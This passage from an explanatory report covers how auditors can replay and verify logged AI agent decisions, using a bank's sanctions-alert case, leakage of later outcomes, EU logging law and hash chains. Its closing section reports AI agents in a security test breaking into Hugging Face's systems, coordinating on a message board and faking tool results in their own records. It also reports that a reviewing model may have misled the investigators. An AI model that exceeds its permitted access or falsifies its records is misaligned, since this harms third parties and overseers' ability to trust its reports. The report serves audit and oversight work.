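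| 2 | dismiss | 1 | dismiss | yes |
| 3 | escalate | 1 | dismiss | no |
| 4 | dismiss | 1 | dismiss | yes |
| 5 | dismiss | 0 | escalate | no |
| 6 | escalate | 1 | escalate | yes |
| 7 | dismiss | 1 | escalate | no |
| 8 | escalate | 0 | dismiss | no |

Four alerts count, and their scores add up to three, so the estimate for the new model is 3/4, or 0.75. (Four alerts are far too few for a real estimate.)

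If the logged action was chosen at random from *K* equally likely actions, it matches the new model's choice with probability 1/*K* in every case, so the matching cases are a random sample of all cases. Li and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the replay continues until it has a fixed number of matches. With a log of fixed length, the number of matches is random and the estimate may not be exactly unbiased, but for a system that doesn't learn along the way, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the log's length.

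The replay method was tested on Yahoo's front page, where some visitors saw an article chosen at random from a pool of about 20. The site recorded about 40 million of these random displays over ten days in November 2009, and a replay would keep about one in 20 of them. The estimated click rates were very close to the actual rates in a separate group of visitors who saw the articles picked by the system being tested, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole.

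Without random decisions, the same calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose a bank has 1,000 alerts, 800 easy and 200 hard, and always dismisses the easy ones and escalates the hard ones. The new model dismisses everything, which would be right for 99% of the easy alerts and 70% of the hard ones, or 93.2% overall. But its choices match the log only on the easy alerts, so the calculation leaves out the hard ones and gives an estimate of 99%.

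### When the actions had unequal probabilities

A bank can still use the log if it chose actions at random with unequal probabilities, as long as it knows what they were. Li and colleagues suggest discarding further cases until the sample is balanced. A less wasteful method is *inverse-propensity weighting*, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces back to work on surveys by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. It gives more weight to matches that were unlikely to occur:

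*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *mᵢrᵢ* / *pᵢ*,

where *n* is the number of all logged cases and *pᵢ* is the probability with which the old system chose the logged action in case *i*. If that probability is 0.1, the action appears in about one in ten such cases, and each appearance counts ten times. On average, every case then counts once.

For example, a bank escalates 1,000 small payments with probability 0.1 and 1,000 large ones with probability 0.5. The new model would escalate them all, and the bank wants to know how often this would be justified. In the log, 2 of the 100 escalated small payments and 100 of the 500 escalated large ones were justified. The simple average of these matching cases is 102/600, or 17%. Weighting each case by the inverse of its escalation probability gives (2/0.1 + 100/0.5) / 2,000 = 220/2,000, or 11%. The lower figure is correct because large payments make up half of all cases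 but five sixths of the matching ones.

Small probabilities make the estimate unstable. At a probability of 0.001, a single justified escalation would count a thousand times. At zero, the method fails because the log contains no cases to weight.

### Why most agent logs don't qualify

Many systems always take the action they consider best, so every alternative has a probability of zero. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives the example of online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that all existing estimators "fail drastically" on such logs. It proposes using the randomness in users' clicks, but a bank has no obvious equivalent. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) describes the same problem in the logs of language-model agents when the new system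 takes actions that the old one never took.

A model that samples its answers is a little better in this respect. The source model dismisses the importer's alert in about one run in five. The bank didn't record this probability in August, but it can estimate it with frozen replays while the model is still available. That works for borderline alerts, but if the model escalates an alert in all twenty replays, the probability of "dismiss" could be anywhere from zero to more than 10%, and the weight for a dismissal could be anything from about ten upwards. The probability also has to describe what the bank did, so it must include the effects of retries and of officers who overrule the agent.

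Another option is to estimate the probabilities from the log. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did this for a health coach that chose a tool and a style of answer at each turn. The estimates were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for the tool and 5 for the style. The paper evaluates only single turns and doesn't claim an unbiased estimate of the coach's long-run value.

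The number of matches falls quickly as runs get longer. If an agent makes four choices and the new model matches the log on each with probability one half, only one run in 16 counts. If the actions are free text, almost no run will match exactly. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore trains a simulator on old runs and lets the new model act inside it. This avoids the need for matches, but errors in the simulator carry over into the estimate, which is why Li and colleagues had rejected simulators for news articles.

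The bank could create better data by sending a random 2% of dismissed alerts to an investigator. This would do little harm beyond a delay, whereas deciding possible sanctions breaches at random would be irresponsible. With 7,000 dismissals, the bank would investigate 140 alerts, each representing 50 dismissals. If one investigation finds a real problem, the best estimate is 50 problems among all the dismissals, with a 95% interval from one or two to about 270. The bank would need a larger sample, or several months of sampling, to distinguish between two good models.

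### When the new model knows how it ended

Suppose newspapers report the arrest of the payee's director in September. In 2027, the auditor gives the August file to a new model, which escalates in all twenty runs. The new model may be more careful than the source model, or its training data may have included reports of the arrest. A frozen replay preserves the original tool results, but it can't remove later information from the new model's training.

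Knowing the outcome also biases people's judgments. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research, going back to Fischhoff in 1975, in which people who learned how something ended overstated how likely it had seemed beforehand. Officers who adjudicate a disagreement should therefore give their verdict before they learn about the arrest. It is harder to withhold the outcome from a model whose training data included the news. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), instructing a model to ignore later events doesn't work because it can't reliably identify when it learned something. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes training models to use only what was public on a given date.

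Researchers who test models on past events call this *temporal leakage*. They usually check for it by comparing a model's scores before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data end. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' documented cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. This is probably because models legitimately know more about the months close to their cutoff, an advantage that fades over time. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate leakage from this advantage, however many questions the auditor adds.

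Even a vague memory can distort the results a lot. In their model, leaked knowledge pulls an honest forecast *h* part of the way towards the true outcome *Y*:

forecast = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wY*,

where *w* runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model knows the answer). They measure errors with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Leakage reduces this error by a share of 1 − (1 − *w*)². Say an honest model gives the director a 20% chance of being the sanctioned man, and he is. Its score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. With *w* = 0.5, the forecast rises to 60% and the score falls to 0.16. Half of the leaked information has removed three quarters of the error.

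The effect is largest for events that surprised people and that the training data covered well. The new model's training data might include a large fraud case or a famous name on a sanctions list, but it probably doesn't include an ordinary furniture importer.

The auditor can't measure leakage from the scores alone. If the cutoff date is known, a sudden drop in performance at that date points to leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Alternatively, the auditor can compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question, though a weak comparison model makes the leakage look larger than it is. Zhang and Stadie tested both methods on pairs of models, with leaked information planted in one model of each pair, and the methods detected it.

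The bank's simplest precaution is to test a new model on alerts whose decisions and outcomes both came after the model's cutoff. Since companies release models often, these alerts will usually be recent. The auditor can't choose the date of the importer's alert, so they should report the new model's cutoff next to its escalation rate.

### Searching the web as it was

The new model may also find the outcome during the replay if it can search the web. Many researchers have tried to prevent this with search engines' date filters. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 forecasting questions, asking for pages from before each question opened.

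| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page that strongly hints at the answer | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer away | 41% | 55% |

They found four ways in which later information gets through:

- Someone updates an old page. A database of missile tests from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article has new links beside it. One from 2016 appeared next to a headline about a launch in December 2023.
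- The date on the page is wrong. A page "last updated" in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- Something is missing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 contained no war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

A language model then answered 93 of the questions. Its average Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, barely better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and 0.11 with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer. The same model had judged which pages leaked, so it may have made the same mistakes in both roles, although its ratings mostly agreed with those of two human annotators. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on an average question would be smaller.

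Some researchers now use collections of web pages saved at the time. In *FutureSim* (2026), agents can read only stored news articles, which the software releases one day at a time. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combine an archive of 20.1 million news pages, all captured before 1 July 2026, with a live search, and use a language model to screen the search results. The model withheld 16% of the pages. It isn't given the question or its answer, so it can screen pages only by date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter that, according to Wang and colleagues, is given the answer. That filter once withheld a legitimate prediction because the prediction had come true.

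The search ranking can also leak outcomes. If today's Google ranks the archived pages, those that later became important will rank higher. The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that questions written from news reports favour events that happened, because newspapers seldom report that something didn't happen. If the bank replayed only alerts that later turned into fraud cases, a model that escalated every alert would get a perfect score.

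### Keeping the answers out of the replay

Outcomes can also enter a replay through the bank's own software. If the program rebuilds the customer profile from today's database, the profile may contain the line "alert 7731 closed, no match". To prevent this, the bank can seal the saved state and add the outcomes only after all replays finish.

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests such a procedure for *cascades*, systems that try a small, cheap model first and call a larger one only if needed. Researchers often test cascades on stored answers, so a faulty program can read the large model's answer, or even the correct one, before it decides whether to call the large model. Its final scores and costs may still look normal.

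CascadeLedger records every call and every answer the program reads, then freezes the record before adding the correct answers for scoring. The first checks look for contradictions in the record, such as an answer that the program read without a matching call. But a program that reads hidden information without leaving an entry would pass these checks, so Hu and colleagues added a second test. They change something the program shouldn't know yet, such as the correct answer, and rerun the program with the same visible information and the same random draws. If it acts differently, it must have used the hidden information.

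The first set of checks found 99.8% of the faults that left a trace in the record but none of the unrecorded peeks. With the second test, the system also caught 99.8% of the peeks, and it raised no false alarms on clean runs. The faults changed the conclusion in 784 (34%) of the 2,304 comparisons between cascades that Hu and colleagues corrupted and then recalculated from clean records.

These detection rates would probably be lower for other systems. The researchers planted the faults themselves, and the main experiments used school mathematics questions and small Qwen models. The test also covers only the kinds of hidden information the auditor thinks to change, and it assumes that the recording software does not falsify its records.

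The bank could use the second test almost unchanged. It would replace "no match" with "match confirmed" in its case database, rebuild the importer's request and compare the two versions, which should be identical down to the last character. This check doesn't need a model. The check can't detect what a new model learned about the director in training, because editing the bank's database doesn't change the model's weights.

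## Who may keep and replay the records, and can they be trusted?

To investigate the importer's complaint, the auditor needs the full file from 3 August and permission to send it to the companies that run the replay models. The law may require the bank to keep part of that file, but it limits how long the bank can keep it and who else can receive it. Anyone who relies on the replays must also trust that the file is complete and unaltered, although the bank usually holds the only copy.

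### What does EU law require?

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used for hiring, education and credit assessment. An agent that reviews payment alerts is probably not in this category, since the closest listed use is credit assessment. The requirement would apply if the bank used a similar agent to recommend which people should get loans.

*Article 12* of the Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". The logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or model responses. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, who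 verified the results and the input behind each match, but the list doesn't include inputs that produced no match.

Taken literally, the article requires event logs, not saved states. For the loan agent, an entry with the time, the model and the recommendation might be enough. But that entry wouldn't show that the agent had applied a withdrawn lending rule, which is the kind of risk the logs should help people find.

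Some readers of the article therefore expect more. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, interprets it as requiring a log of model calls and their metadata, partly so that a company can find the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. At the bank, for example, an investigator might wrongly assume that the agent had already confirmed the director's identity. Both are interpretations, and a company that follows the narrower one may have nothing to send to a second model.

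Companies that use a high-risk system must keep the logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that other laws, particularly data protection law, can override this. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a matching duty for the companies that provide such systems, citing Article 19. The limit to logs under a company's control matters for hosted models, because a bank can't keep hidden reasoning that it never received.

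Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as quoted by the compliance software company Cyberday, requires financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law to keep the logs as part of the documentation that law requires. How long the bank stores its loan agent's logs therefore depends on banking rules as well as the AI Act. In the US, examiners concentrate on a bank's decision process, according to the FFIEC manual. A saved state would be good evidence of that process, but a duty to document a decision doesn't necessarily require the bank to make it replayable.

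The AI Act's logging duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already regulates.

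### Replaying a file discloses it again

The importer is a company, but its file names one of the payee's directors and suggests he may be on a sanctions list. He may never have dealt with the bank or heard of the alert. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bank can keep and use such information only as needed for a specific, lawful purpose. Investigating a complaint is probably such a purpose, but trying out every new model on the information would be harder to justify.

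The source model's provider already received the file on 3 August, so replaying it there discloses little new. If the auditor also uses models from two other companies, those companies receive the director's name too, perhaps in other countries, and may store the requests for a while to look for misuse. VDE, a German engineering association, lists a data protection impact assessment among the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. If the bank's assessment covers only the source model's provider, the bank will probably have to extend it before replaying files elsewhere.

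The bank could *redact* the file, removing or replacing names and other identifying details before the replay. OpenAI did this with the conversations in its deployment simulation. In the importer's case, however, the recommendation depends on how similar two names are. If the file shows only that "Person A" partly matches "Person B", the replay model can't judge the match. Invented names that overlap to a similar degree would work better, but they might still suggest a different nationality or be more common than the real ones.

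The auditor can measure the effect of redaction by running the source model on both the original and the redacted file. If the model escalates the original in 80% of runs and the redacted file in 55%, redaction has changed its decisions. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 50 runs of each version. The bank should also keep the original under restricted access and redact only the copies it sends out, because it cannot recover a name that it removed before saving the file.

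If the bank runs open-weight models on its own computers, the file never leaves the bank. But these replays can't show how a hosted model would decide, and a small local model may be a poor second opinion, as the comparison by Hossain and colleagues suggests. A reasonable compromise is to replay the original file on the source model and on a local model, and to send only redacted files to anyone else.

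Deleting the files early also reduces the risk. The bank could run twenty replays in the week of the decision, keep the result (sixteen escalations and four dismissals) and delete the text after six months. If the importer complains in the eighth month, the auditor still knows the decision was fairly close, but can no longer try another model or remove the policy extract to see how much it mattered. If a complaint arrives before the deadline, the bank should keep that file.

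### Can the bank store only hashes?

A stricter option is to store a hash of each text instead of the text itself. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this by default. The tool uses language models to help engineers work out how a system, such as a car's automatic emergency brake, could cause harm. The researchers also analysed the tool itself in this way, and the hazards they found included failing to log a model call and failing to distinguish results from different model versions. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for the tool, including logging every call, recording the model version and storing only hashes to limit the data it keeps.

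For each call, the log contains the time, the model, the temperature, the seed, the token counts and the hashes of the prompt and the response. The tool stores the full texts only if the user asks for them. Another file records the command that started the run, along with hashes of the system description and the tool's instructions. Tetteh and colleagues write that a reviewer can replay any row of their results from one recorded command.

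In this report's terms, that is a live rerun, because the tool calls the models again from the first step. The prompt for the second step contains the model's answer to the first, so any difference carries over. In three runs reported in the paper, at temperature zero and without any special instructions, the tool listed an average of 143 unsafe actions, with a standard deviation of 26. The runs differed only in their seed, which should have no effect at temperature zero, so the hosted models probably answered the same requests differently. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that providers don't guarantee identical output, and they rely on the hashes to prove what the tool sent and received.

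If the bank stored only the hash of the importer's request, it would have nothing to replay. It could try to rebuild the request from the old customer profile, the sanctions result and version 12 of its instructions, and then hash the rebuilt text. If the two hashes match, the rebuilt text is exact and the auditor can use it. If they don't, the auditor can't tell whether the cause is an extra space or a missing policy extract. Hash-only logs are therefore useful mainly when the bank keeps the parts of the request elsewhere, which means it still holds the personal data.

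A hash can also reveal a short text to anyone who guesses it. If the model's whole answer is either "escalate" or "dismiss", two guesses are enough. Someone who knows everything in a request except a date of birth has to try only about 36,500 dates to cover a century. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and keeping that string secret.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

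Hashes are more useful for showing that nobody has altered a record. In a *hash chain*, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, content of entry *n*),

where H is the hash function. A short chain might look like this. (The hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
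| 1 | alert 7730, dismiss | 4f1a |
| 2 | alert 7731, escalate | 9c07 |
| 3 | alert 7732, dismiss | d25e |

Suppose that after the importer complains, an employee changes "escalate" to "dismiss" in entry 2. When the auditor recalculates the chain, entry 2's hash is e3b8 instead of 9c07. Entry 3's hash no longer matches either, because it depends on the one before it. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain.

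An employee who controls the whole log could replace the later hashes too. To guard against this, the bank can send the latest hash, d25e in this example, to its outside auditor every evening. That hash depends on all three entries, so the employee can't then change any of them without the auditor finding out. But the auditor can't use the hash to detect a change made on the afternoon of 3 August, before the bank sends it.

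The bank can delete the importer's file without invalidating the chain if each entry contains only the hash of a saved state and the bank stores the text separately.

However, a valid chain doesn't prove that the bank recorded everything. If the program never logged a second sanctions check, the chain is still valid. NovaFabric seals its records, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that by default a fault in its recorder doesn't stop the agent, so a sealed record can have gaps. Finding a gap requires a separate source, such as the sanctions provider's bill. If the provider bills the bank for 412 checks in August and the log contains 411, the log is missing one.

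The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it. If a tool result was already false when it reached the log, the chain protects it like any other entry.

### What do outside auditors receive?

So far, the auditor in the importer's case has had everything the bank saved, but outside investigators usually get only what the company gives them. A recent investigation of OpenAI shows how much this can affect their findings.

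In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. OpenAI invited two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. They describe their work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

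The three spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and the contents of a message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They stand by those conclusions, but say some of their judgement calls were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

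The investigators' first records were far from complete. By the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. To check how complete these were, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. They could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check with more messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

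OpenAI then supplied a larger set of transcripts, selected with a simple search for any agent that had used the board. In this set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages, and probably the right agent for six more. They estimate that the final set covers a little over 90% of activity on the board. They learned only from these transcripts that some agents had successfully faked tool results in their own records. Over 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes, though all those the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. A hash chain over these transcripts would still have been valid, so it would not have revealed the fakes.

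The sampling check would suit the bank too. An auditor could pick 100 held payments at random from the payment system and look for the matching saved states. If the bank's agent team chose the files, it might leave out embarrassing ones or miss some by searching for the wrong words.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made several mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

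The report describes searches, classifications and reconstructions of the agents' actions, but no replays. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack. Repeatedly replaying the moment when each agent learned about it could have helped show whether the other 500 had a reason to stay out or might have joined on another run. The investigators couldn't do this for the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators did have access to GPT-5.6 Sol and could in principle have replayed its decisions with simulated tools, but they had little time to do so in six days.

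A developer could sensibly shut down a dangerous model but keep its weights in a secure environment, with no connection to real systems, and run replays there on an investigator's instructions. The investigators would then have to trust the developer to run the right model and return every result. A bank's auditor has the same problem with a hosted model, and sending the requests directly to the provider solves only part of it. Outsiders without access have to use public collections such as WildChat, which contain none of the decisions people are complaining about.
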